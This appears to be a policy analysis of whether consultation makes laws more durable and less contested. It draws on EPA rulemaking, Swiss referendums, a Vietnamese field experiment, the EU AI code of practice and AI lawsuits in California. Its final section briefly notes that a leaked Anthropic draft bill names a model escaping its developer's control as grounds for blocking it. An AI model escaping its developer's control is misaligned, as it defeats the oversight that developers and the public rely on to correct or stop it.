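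A new law may also create groups that will resist its repeal, such as subsidy recipients, compliance officers and people who come to rely on a benefit. Ragusa uses the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, as an example. Republicans campaigned against it for years and won unified control of the government in 2016, but failed to repeal it, although they did cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. Several Republican-led states have since used the law to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, so repeal would now take coverage from many of the party's own constituents. These beneficiaries have a reason to defend the law whether or not anyone consulted them before it passed.

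According to Ragusa, repeal is most likely within ten years of passage and then becomes much rarer, as such interests become established. The high-risk period in the European data is far shorter, at 20 to 30 months. But the European study covered amendments of every size, and legislatures may correct details quickly while taking years to assemble a majority for repeal.

Part of the early risk may reflect learning. *Political Learning from Rare Events*, a paper on why politicians close government agencies, models them as closing an agency only after they have learned how it performs. Since that takes time, the risk of closure should first rise and then fall, rather than fall steadily with the agency's age, as an older claim holds. Something similar could explain why legislatures amend so many laws in the second or third year, when the first evidence of how those laws work comes in. Consultation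 could replace some of that learning, because firms can tell officials in advance about some of the problems they would otherwise discover in practice, but it cannot reveal problems that firms themselves will notice only once the law applies.

Estimates of how long laws last also depend heavily on what counts as a law's end. *How long do policy changes matter?*, which studies policies put to referendums in US states, estimates that half of the policies would still be in effect after about 50 years. With a constant hazard of 1.5% a month, as in the example above, half of all laws would be amended for the first time in under four years. The gap is wide mainly because a law can be amended many times while its core policy survives. For the same reason, a procedure that prevents a third of first amendments might barely change the chance that a policy is still in effect after 20 years.

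### What happened in Switzerland

Swiss researchers have tested consultation itself in Switzerland, where it has a clear political purpose. Opponents of a new federal law can force a popular vote on it by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. Swissinfo counts 2,459 acts that have been open to this optional referendum since 1874. Opponents forced a vote on 177 of them (7%), and voters rejected 78.

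In 1970, the political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued that the threat of a referendum explains why Swiss governments consult so widely before a bill reaches parliament. A group that can force a referendum could undo years of work at the last moment, so officials bring it into negotiations early and look for a text it can accept. Sciarini (2022) shows in *Le processus législatif* that the share of legislative acts put out for consultation rose from 39% in the early 1970s to 53% between 2003 and 2015. The government sends its draft to the cantons, political parties and interest groups, and anyone else may also reply.

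Sciarini (2011), in *Les effets de la consultation sur les processus de décision*, found that holding a consultation made no difference to the chance that opponents forced a referendum. If Neidhart was right about what consultation achieves, consulted laws should have faced fewer referendums. Consultation also did not reduce conflict in parliament in the 1995–1999 term, which Sciarini and colleagues measured by the votes in both chambers and the number of times a bill had to go back and forth between them. In some cases conflict was greater after a consultation. Sciarini's explanation is that consultation makes parties and interest groups take public positions, which they then defend in parliament.

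Allowing for other factors, consulted laws also took 26 months longer from the start of work to the end of the process. The window for replies normally lasts only three months. Sciarini concludes that the rest of the extra time goes on preparing the consultation, analysing the answers, coordinating between departments and settling the final text.

The Swiss evidence also has a selection problem. Officials consult more often on bills that are important or likely to cause conflict, which are the bills opponents would most want to challenge. Sciarini's comparison accounts for other characteristics of the bills, but officials can often anticipate opposition from information that is not in the dataset. Referendums are also so rare that a modest benefit would be hard to detect in a single parliamentary term. Neidhart's argument is partly about the system as a whole. Groups may choose not to challenge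 one law because they expect a hearing on the next, in which case comparing individual laws would not reveal the benefit.

A more favourable study, by Thomas Sägesser, examined 14 new or completely revised federal laws and judged that consultation had considerable influence on them. Sciarini replies that the changes were minor in six of the 14, and that Sägesser had no unconsulted laws for comparison, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The two studies also examine different effects, since consultation could improve a law's content without making anyone less inclined to oppose it.

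An early, informal round of consultation with a few key groups did seem to reduce conflict in parliament in some cases. Sciarini points out that this is also the least open form of consultation, because officials choose whom to talk to and the public cannot see what they agree. A study of the Swiss cantons by Stefan Neubert likewise found that closed procedures were better suited to compromise, while open ones were better for testing technical quality and informing the public. Sciarini treats this trade-off as a hypothesis, and there is still little evidence for it.

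A Swiss referendum takes place before a law comes into force, so these results concern whether a law takes effect, not how long it lasts afterwards. They still weaken the argument that consultation makes laws last by winning over opponents. Groups that remain willing to fight a law in a referendum will probably also press a later parliament to change it.

### What consultation adds to the politics

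Brenner and Fazekas's successive models show roughly how much of the association remains after accounting for other causes. When they controlled only for differences between countries, assessed laws had a rate of first amendment 42% lower than other laws. Adding changes of government, the law's length, its time in parliament and economic growth reduced this gap to about 35%. The gap for repeated amendments shrank more, from almost 50% to about 30%. Some laws drop out of the fuller models because of missing data, so the added causes don't account for all of the shrinkage, but a good part of the apparent benefit for repeated amendments seems to come from the kind of law and the politics around it.

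The remaining difference could still reflect causes that nobody measured, such as how bitterly people fought over each bill or who stood to gain from keeping it. The studies of ideological change, coalitions and repeal do not measure consultation, so no one has yet compared its effect with the effects of those political factors in a single analysis across many countries and decades. Consultation most plausibly reduces amendments modestly in some systems, probably most after a change of government, and has no detectable effect in others. An effect as large as a third from consultation alone would be surprising given the British and Swiss results.

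Any protection that consultation gives a law also depends on the procedure for amending it later. If a government must consult again first, opponents of the change get the same warning and opportunity to organise that opponents of the original law had. If it can skip that step, the original consultation may do little to protect the law. In 2025 the European Commission put forward several omnibus proposals, each of which would amend a group of existing laws at once. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), none of those published by mid-November had gone through a full public consultation or a proper impact assessment, although they reopened commitments that earlier legislators had made. Later that month the Commission proposed amending the EU AI Act through another omnibus.

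## Whether consulted rules are challenged less and obeyed more

Even if no legislature changes a law, it can fail because a court blocks it or the firms it covers ignore it. Consultation could reduce both risks if consulted companies see less reason to sue and more reason to cooperate. Much of the evidence on lawsuits comes from the EPA, which has negotiated more rules with outsiders than any other US agency. The best evidence on compliance comes from a randomised experiment in Vietnam.

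### Lawsuits over negotiated rules

If any form of consultation prevents lawsuits, it should be negotiated rulemaking, because the people most likely to sue help write the rule. In the 1990s, many officials believed that negotiation did prevent lawsuits. The National Performance Review, the Clinton administration's project to improve the federal government, reported that opponents had challenged 80% of the EPA's rules in court before negotiation brought the rate down to 20%.

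Coglianese found that no research supported the claim that 80% of EPA's rules were challenged in court. The figure came from speeches by William Ruckelshaus, who had run EPA, and journalists, officials and scholars repeated it for years. Some applied it to all the agency's decisions, others to its rules, and others only to its major rules. The true rate for EPA's rules was about 26%. Coglianese also found that opponents had gone to court over six of the 12 negotiated rules that the agency had finished.

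Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If negotiated rules had the same 26% chance of a challenge as the rest, six or more of the 12 would be challenged about 6% of the time by chance. The comparison may also be slightly unfair, since the 26% presumably includes minor rules that nobody would pay to fight. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that negotiation greatly reduces lawsuits. If the true rate for negotiated rules were 20%, as the Clinton administration believed, six or more challenges would occur only about 2% of the time. Agencies also preferred to negotiate uncontroversial rules, which should have kept the number of lawsuits down.

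EPA's rule on reformulated gasoline, a cleaner fuel for smoggy cities, drew lawsuits even though carmakers, oil companies, renewable fuel producers and environmental groups had negotiated it. One press report called their agreement nearly litigation-proof. Within ten days of the final rule's publication, Texaco sued EPA, as did the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association that had represented oil companies in the negotiations. They objected to a provision for publishing information about individual refiners that the companies wanted to keep confidential. Another oil company, Amerada Hess, argued that two sets of limits in the rule were inconsistent, and EPA admitted the error. An association of about 200 tank truck companies, which had no seat at the talks, sued because the rule made its members liable for substandard fuel that they had only transported. EPA agreed to revise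 the rule in response to each of these suits. Venezuela and Brazil also won a case at the World Trade Organization over the rule's treatment of foreign refiners.

The inconsistent limits weaken the idea that consultation catches drafting errors, because the industry's own experts had spent months on the agreement. The truckers' suit reflects the more basic problem that a committee of 25 cannot include everyone with a reason to sue. The same thing happened after a less formal negotiation in 1991, which is not among the 12 rules. Environmental groups and the owners of a coal-fired power plant agreed to cut the plant's sulphur emissions by 90% to improve visibility at the Grand Canyon. Five irrigation districts that bought electricity from the plant then sued, because they expected to pay more for it. They lost, but the court didn't decide the case until a year and a half after EPA had issued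 the rule.

Philip Harter, an advocate of negotiation who disputed Coglianese's figures on time, also counted lawsuits differently. He told Congress in 1996 that nobody had gone to court over a negotiated rule that the agency issued intact. On this view, a suit over a clause that the agency changed or added after the talks counts against the agency, not negotiation. That is reasonable in principle but hard to apply. The American Petroleum Institute later complained that the nitrogen oxide limits in the second phase of the gasoline rule contradicted the negotiated agreement, while EPA maintained that the agreement covered only the first phase. Coglianese replied that even Harter's narrow claim was wrong, because outsiders had challenged rules that the participants found acceptable.

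Harter's approach would also have to exclude many cases to change the conclusion. Dropping three of the six challenges would lower the challenge rate for negotiated rules to 25%, about the same as for EPA rules in general. A fair comparison would then also have to drop similar suits against ordinary rules.

Freeman and Langbein (2001), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, objected that time and litigation are only two aspects of the process. In the interviews they relied on, participants who had negotiated an EPA rule were more satisfied than those who had gone through the ordinary procedure. This can be true even if negotiation prevents no lawsuits, because some of the plaintiffs were outsiders, whom the interviews did not cover. A company may also be happy with the process and still sue over one expensive clause. Coglianese's earlier research found that litigation often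 coexists with a good working relationship between a firm and its regulator.

### How few rules reach a judge

Consultation may not be able to reduce litigation much, because most rules never face a serious challenge. In *Litigating EPA Rules*, Coglianese and Daniel Walters combined earlier studies with new data to cover the agency's first fifty years. They found that courts reviewed and invalidated its rules at a "fairly modest" rate, according to Penn Law's *Prof. Coglianese's research debunks myth that EPA is an agency 'besieged by litigation'* (2020). The agency's relationship with the courts also seems to have stabilised early in its history.

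Wagner, in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, examined all 90 of EPA's emission standards for toxic air pollutants, the same rules that Pierce used in the debate over ossification. Courts reviewed only 8% of them, or about seven. This is much lower than Coglianese's 26%, but Coglianese counted all challenges filed, while Wagner counted only cases that continued to a judgment. The suits over reformulated gasoline, which EPA dealt with through settlements and amendments, would appear only in Coglianese's count.

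There are two explanations for the low numbers. Coglianese and Walters suggest that EPA's staff have learned to manage the risk of litigation, presumably in part by answering comments thoroughly. If so, the low rate is partly a benefit of consultation. Wagner's explanation is more pessimistic. Because regulated companies can afford long and expensive lawsuits, their comments carry an implicit threat, and an agency may give them what they want before they need to sue. Lawsuits would be rare in either case, so we can't tell from their number which explanation is right.

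A court victory does not always change much, either. Environmental and other public interest groups won nearly all the cases they brought against the 90 standards. But EPA ignored or narrowly interpreted most of the decisions that struck down its standards, and it had not issued replacements. Wagner therefore doubts that the courts protect the public from weak rules as well as legal scholars tend to assume.

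### Procedural and constitutional challenges

How well consultation protects a law in court depends on the grounds for challenging it. A US court can set aside an agency's rule because the agency failed to take comments or to answer an important one. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a rule on processing smoked fish. The Food and Drug Administration had not disclosed the scientific data it relied on or answered a comment that the required treatment would ruin whitefish as a commercial product.

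Wagner cites an estimate that poor explanations by the agency account for nearly 40% of the cases in which courts throw out a rule. The agency can usually fix this by taking comments again, writing a better justification and reissuing much the same rule, although this may take years. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act bars courts from giving a negotiated rule more deference than any other.

In the UK, people can challenge a government decision in court because the consultation on it was flawed, sometimes even where no statute required the government to consult. Courts expect a public body that consults to do so while its plans can still change, to explain them well enough for people to respond, to allow enough time and to consider the answers conscientiously. In 2007 the High Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in deciding to support new nuclear power stations, because its consultation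 was inadequate. Ministers consulted again and reached the same decision the following year. Such challenges are possible only against the decisions and regulations of ministers and other public bodies, so courts can't strike down an act of Parliament for poor consultation.

Courts can't strike down an American statute for lack of public consultation either. State constitutions do impose some procedural rules on legislatures. California's, for example, requires the final text of a bill to be public for 72 hours before the vote, but that rule doesn't require legislators to invite comments or answer them. Opponents of a statute instead argue that it violates the constitution or that federal law preempts it, and neither argument depends on whom the legislature listened to. If a statute compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, the state has to change the law even if it held good hearings.

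Consultation can still help a statute indirectly. Someone may point out a constitutional weakness while there is time to redraft, and the state may later be able to use the hearing record to explain why it needed the law. A current lawsuit over AI in California gives some idea of how much this helps.

### xAI's suit against California

California's AB 2013, which the governor signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, such as who owns the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use. Outsiders had a chance to speak before it passed. The Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing in April 2024, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for oversight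 of AI, endorsed the bill that year, according to the center's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case continued. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes how the judge dealt with each of the company's claims:

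| Claim | xAI's argument | The judge's response |
|---|---|---|
| Taking of property (Fifth Amendment) | The summary would reveal trade secrets, and the state offers no compensation | xAI wrote about the industry in general terms and did not identify secrets of its own |
| Compelled speech (First Amendment) | The law forces xAI to speak, so the state must pass the strictest test | The summary is probably commercial speech, for which an easier test applies, and xAI had not shown that it was likely to win |
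| Vagueness | The law does not define terms such as "dataset" | xAI used the word throughout its own complaint with apparent ease |

The speech claim came closest to succeeding, and its outcome depends mostly on which test applies. Under strict scrutiny, California would have to prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is tightly fitted to that interest. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The judge found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because there was still little evidence on whether the law goes too far. Several groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, want the appeals court to use a more lenient test for purely factual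 and uncontroversial disclosures. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises its brief.

The legislature's record has played a small part on both sides. xAI quoted language about datasets "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" to argue that the law was really aimed at biased data, a politically controversial subject. Bernal gave this little weight because the language came from advocacy documents by the California Labor Federation, a union body, and not from any legislator. A less careful judge might have treated a supporter's submission as evidence of the state's motives. On the other side, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) cites the April 2024 hearing and several legislative analyses to argue that California has substantial interests in the disclosures. So a hearing can help show what a law is for, but a court may still find that purpose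 insufficient.

Better consultation might have changed the text of AB 2013 in ways that weakened xAI's property claim. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that SB 53, a later California law on frontier AI, explicitly lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Applying AB 2013 to models released before the law existed may also help xAI, because a claim of lost property depends partly on whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information confidential. Anyone commenting on the bill could have raised both points. But a redaction clause would not satisfy a company that objects to having to speak at all. In its appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

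The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard arguments in the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Bernal has paused the rest of the case, but developers must still publish their summaries. The appeals judges only have to decide whether xAI should get a temporary injunction, but the legal test they choose could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine the disclosure duties in SB 53 and in similar laws in New York and Illinois. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

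The Ninth Circuit's treatment of another set of California disclosure laws suggests that a law's content matters more than how it was prepared. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce challenged the state's climate reporting laws under the First Amendment, according to the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In November 2026 the appeals court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it temporarily blocked the duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If the judges were distinguishing what a company knows directly from more speculative matters, a summary of training data would probably count as direct knowledge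 and so be safer from challenge.

xAI has brought similar suits elsewhere. It sued Colorado in April 2026 over that state's AI law, and in July it sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, again under the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A company with constitutional objections to regulation, and enough money to pursue them, is unlikely to drop them because it had a chance to comment.

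### The Vietnam experiment

Most firms never sue, so for them the more important question is whether consultation makes them comply. Comparing industries or countries is a poor way to find out, because governments that consult carefully probably also enforce carefully, and the firms that choose to comment may already be more cooperative.

Edmund Malesky and Markus Taussig avoided both problems in a field experiment, reported in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* (2019). They randomly chose which Vietnamese firms would get a chance to comment on a draft regulation. These firms later took a more favourable view of the government's authority to regulate them, were more willing to let auditors into their factories, and complied better with the regulation.

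Firms were randomly given the opportunity to comment, so prior attitudes are unlikely to explain the difference. Both groups faced the same regulation, so any improvement that the comments made to its text would have helped them equally. The difference must come from what the opportunity did for the individual firm, such as making it feel that the government had treated it fairly. The experiment therefore supports the OECD's claim about compliance more strongly than anything in the American litigation studies does. It could also understate the total benefit of consultation, since it leaves out any gain from a better regulation.

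### How far the result applies to AI developers

The effect would probably be smaller for frontier AI developers. Firms in Vietnam's one-party state have few formal ways to influence a rule, so they may be pleasantly surprised to be asked for their views. The largest AI companies already employ lobbyists and meet legislators regularly, so they would hardly see a comment period as new recognition, and they don't need one to learn that a law is coming.

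The small number of AI developers matters too. If consultation raised compliance from 50% to 55%, 50 more factories out of 1,000 would comply, which would justify an inexpensive procedure. Among five AI developers, the same increase would average only a quarter of a company. With so few developers, the result depends on how the least willing one behaves, and an average across hundreds of ordinary firms is little help in predicting that. xAI's lawsuits suggest that the least willing developer may be very unwilling to comply.

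The money at stake is another difference. Feeling fairly treated is unlikely to persuade a developer to give up a large commercial advantage, such as secrecy about how it builds its best model or the chance to release that model before a competitor. The Vietnamese result should therefore apply better to the cheaper duties in an AI law, like filing a report on time, than to duties that could delay a product.

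Compliance is also harder to define for AI disclosures. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published something under AB 2013, so a simple count would show that all three complied. xAI posted its summary the day after it filed its lawsuit, and described it as a high-level disclosure that revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and groups their data into broad categories such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data, according to Popular AI. The statute doesn't specify how much detail is enough, and as of January 2026 the attorney general had issued no guidance, as Sokhansanj notes. Consultation might persuade a developer to volunteer more detail, but this would be hard to detect without an agreed standard for what a good summary contains.

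The finding about auditors may be the most relevant to frontier AI. A factory inspector can see much of what happens by walking around, but someone checking an AI developer's safety work depends on the company to provide and explain internal test results. Willing cooperation would therefore matter more in AI, and even a small increase could be useful. But AI developers also have more to hide if a test goes badly, and no experiment has yet measured whether a chance to comment on the rules would make them more open.

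## Whether industry captures consultation

A company may comply with a law more readily because officials treated it fairly, as the Vietnamese experiment suggests, or because it persuaded them to require little. People who say that industry captures consultation may mean that companies send most of the comments, that officials adopt what companies ask for, or that the finished law no longer serves its purpose. Only the last is capture, and it is the hardest to show. A company can send most of the comments without changing the law, and officials may accept a company's correction because it is right.

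### Who takes part

Industry's advantage can be largest before a public consultation opens. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) used EPA's files on its 90 toxic air standards to count the agency's informal contacts with outsiders before it proposed each rule. Industry averaged about 84 contacts per rule, while public interest groups averaged fewer than one. Some imbalance was unavoidable because the law bases these standards on what the cleanest existing plants achieve, and the plants' owners hold much of the data. But when companies discuss emissions data with the agency, they can also argue about the limit while it is still making its main choices.

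In *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues studied comments on the rules that US agencies wrote under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment, and their comments had more success in changing the rules.

Open calls for comment on AI draw a different mix of respondents, at least by headcount. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 13,698 comments from 40 US federal dockets, the public files that agencies keep on a proposal or a request for information. Individuals sent at least 61% of them, but that 61% consisted of short comments that Tran and colleagues excluded from their analysis as unlikely to be substantive. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared government calls for comment on AI in three countries and found that the mix of respondents depended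 on how each government had publicised its call. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the responses and firms 24%.

### Whose requests officials adopt

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) provides the best-known evidence of a bias towards business. It compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US rules, from 1994 to 2001, with the changes that agencies made before finalising those rules. Only business comments influenced the content of the final rules, and their influence grew with the share of comments that came from businesses. Earlier studies had found little sign of such a bias.

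Part of the advantage may come from what businesses write rather than who they are. Tran and colleagues describe a survey of 115 former EPA regulators in which respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A charity that sent equally detailed comments might do equally well, but few charities can afford the engineers and lawyers to write them.

More recent work suggests that agencies answer comments more often than they act on them. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the time, when an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups only to reject what they wanted. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court. Businesses could still account for most of the successful comments, so this is consistent with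 the 2006 result, but a long reply to a company is not evidence of a concession.

A commenter's allies also matter. Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist, found that agencies were especially responsive to coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. Devin Judge-Lord found in *Policy Influence* that coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress, who disproportionately sided with business-led coalitions. Some of the apparent influence of comments may therefore come from politicians.

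Businesses probably have an advantage, but nobody knows how large it is. Tran and colleagues report that computational studies of large collections of comments find at best weak associations between what commenters request and what the final rules contain.

### Whether the law loses its purpose

Suppose a factory asks a regulator to relax a rule on storing chemicals, and the regulator agrees. The change may endanger workers, or it may replace a requirement that nobody could follow with one that works. *How Do Firms Feel About Participation by Their Peers* (Malesky and Taussig, 2019) calls the first possibility "weaker law" and the second "better law", and uses a survey experiment designed to tell them apart.

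Malesky and Taussig showed 121 managers in Ho Chi Minh City real changes to a draft regulation on hazardous chemicals. Some changes came from other firms' comments, and the rest from Vietnam's usual process, in which officials formally consult only safety experts. They randomly assigned some managers to judge the changes by their effect on business performance and others by their effect on worker safety. If firms had mainly weakened the regulation for their own benefit, the managers judging business performance should have preferred the firms' changes.

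Managers were 21% more likely to view a change positively if it came from other firms, even when they did not know where it came from. But this preference appeared mainly among managers thinking about worker safety. Those thinking about business success showed no significant support for either kind of change.

This is some evidence for better law, but a manager's opinion about safety can't replace accident figures, because a manager may sincerely believe that a cheaper rule is safe enough. The comments were less reassuring. Small firms commonly asked for exemptions, sometimes because a clause was too expensive for them. Whether such requests weaken a regulation depends on whether officials know which ones to refuse. The firms that commented were a broad cross-section of ordinary businesses, whereas Malesky and Taussig note that research supporting the weaker-law view focuses on a few elite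 firms with political connections. Frontier AI developers resemble those elite firms more closely.

Companies can also influence a law by controlling what officials know. Wagner calls it "information capture" when well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in the 2,664 comments left after their exclusions. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. They conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone produce information capture.

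That conclusion may be too reassuring for AI. A developer can describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, so a count of citations would miss the information that officials find hardest to check. Tran and colleagues also excluded reports that commenters attached as supplements, and their count can't show which evidence the officials believed.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most detailed case of consultation with AI developers so far. The AI Act puts duties on companies that provide models usable for many tasks. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legislators added these duties late and left them underspecified, so they called for a code to explain how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show another way that it obeys the Act.

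The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups, starting in September 2024. The process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025). The experts published a first draft in November, a second in December and a third in March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July, more than two months after the deadline in the Act.

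Participants did not have equal access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups based on interviews and lobbying papers, describes separate workshops where model providers met the experts who chaired the working groups. Nearly half of those invited were US companies. About 350 other organisations were limited to working groups and crowded plenary sessions, where they submitted questions in advance, voted on which ones the chairs should answer, and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, where they were told that only minor changes were still possible.

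Industry saw the process differently. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, described the working groups as led by members of civil society. Google was right that developers were outnumbered, but a company that can question the drafters directly does not need many allies. According to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), the Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others, but this denial is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops.

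The third draft moved towards the companies on several points. Corporate Europe Observatory gives these examples:

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A risk that providers must assess | A risk to consider only if it is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most powerful capabilities |
| Data obtained from others | Check it for copyright problems | Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
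| Copyright infringement by the model | Prohibit infringing uses | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

Google and Microsoft had asked for the change on discrimination in identical wording, which shows that they coordinated but not that they caused the change. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters had their own reason for it. They thought that developers could not foresee every use of a model, and that the businesses building products on it should answer for human rights violations. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government was also pressing the Commission over the code. Still, the drafters wrote in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that feedback had led to "substantial changes", and they named the provider workshops as one of the channels for the next round of feedback.

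The Act itself is the best standard for judging whether these changes amount to capture. Civil society participants argued in the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that the Act requires providers to assess all systemic risks, whatever duties other companies have. The final code partly reversed the changes. It kept fundamental rights off the list of risks that every provider must assess, but it also requires providers to draw up their own list of further risks that could be systemic. A narrower complaint may be easier to settle. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy they use to develop a model, but the code allegedly exempts them in some circumstances. The European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the alleged discrepancy in February 2026, according to Digital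 Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*.

The two campaign groups behind the investigation also complained to the Ombudswoman about the consultants who supported the drafting. One consultancy, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written contributions, which would give them some influence over what the drafters read. An expert on conflicts of interest whom the campaigners consulted said such ties might be problematic but were not automatically a conflict.

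The companies' strongest leverage was probably their freedom not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the final text existed, that it would not sign. Nemitz (a former Commission director) and Oueslati argue that some in the EU had come to measure the code's success by whether large companies signed it, which let those companies demand changes in return for signing. They also report that a few US companies had private meetings with the Commission late in the process and exclusive access to the latest text. When the code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, urged companies to sign because it was "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

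The companies had better access and got some of what they wanted, but the charge that the code betrays the Act is plausible but unproven. Their advantage seems to have come from the private meetings and the Commission's wish for their signatures, not from the public part of the consultation. The Commission could have weakened the leverage those signatures gave them because, as Nemitz and Oueslati point out, it can adopt a code without the companies' agreement.

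### The US AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal priorities. *People have spoken about Trump's AI plan* (Carvao, 2025) reports more than 10,000 responses. That request probably drew most of the comments that Tran and colleagues collected, so their count may reflect it more than AI dockets in general.

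Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, analysed the responses before the plan came out. Companies broadly supported American leadership and light regulation, though they disagreed among themselves. Civil society groups emphasised reducing risks and holding developers accountable.

It is difficult to say whose comments the administration adopted in its AI plan, because the plan was not a rule and no agency had to explain which comments it had accepted. OpenAI, for example, asked for relief from state AI laws and for a copyright policy that would let developers train on protected works. The plan, published in July 2025, told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, but did not address copyright. The funding provision looks like a partial success for OpenAI. However, President Trump had already ordered in January that the plan should strengthen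 American dominance in AI, so officials may have wanted to discourage state regulation anyway.

A coalition of more than 90 organisations called the administration's plan the work of "Big Tech interests". Public Citizen's *People's AI Action Plan Launches* announced this criticism shortly before the administration presented its agenda, so it reflected what the coalition expected rather than a comparison of the comments with the final text. Such a comparison would have to cover the requests the administration refused as well as those it granted.

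### Lobbying without consultation

Companies would still lobby if governments stopped consulting, and the public would see less of it. Malesky and Taussig note that well-connected firms in Vietnam are widely understood to influence drafts informally. Much of the lobbying over the EU code also happened out of public view. Google and Microsoft sent confidential papers to national governments, and the papers' identical wording became public only because campaigners obtained them.

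A more recent example is a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in the US Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its terms. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom developers could pay, would check the developers' models. The bill would also preempt state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

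Critics compared Anthropic's bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that Anthropic's bill set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, but not the harm of leaving the model available. But Hashim found some parts of Anthropic's bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, including the provisions on developers' security.

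Within three days, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Cimino said that Anthropic had sent the draft to a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas as legislation. He said the revision would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended the damage threshold as taken from California law but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz replied that the changes would not fix the main problem, since the government might need to stop a dangerous model before arguing about it in court.

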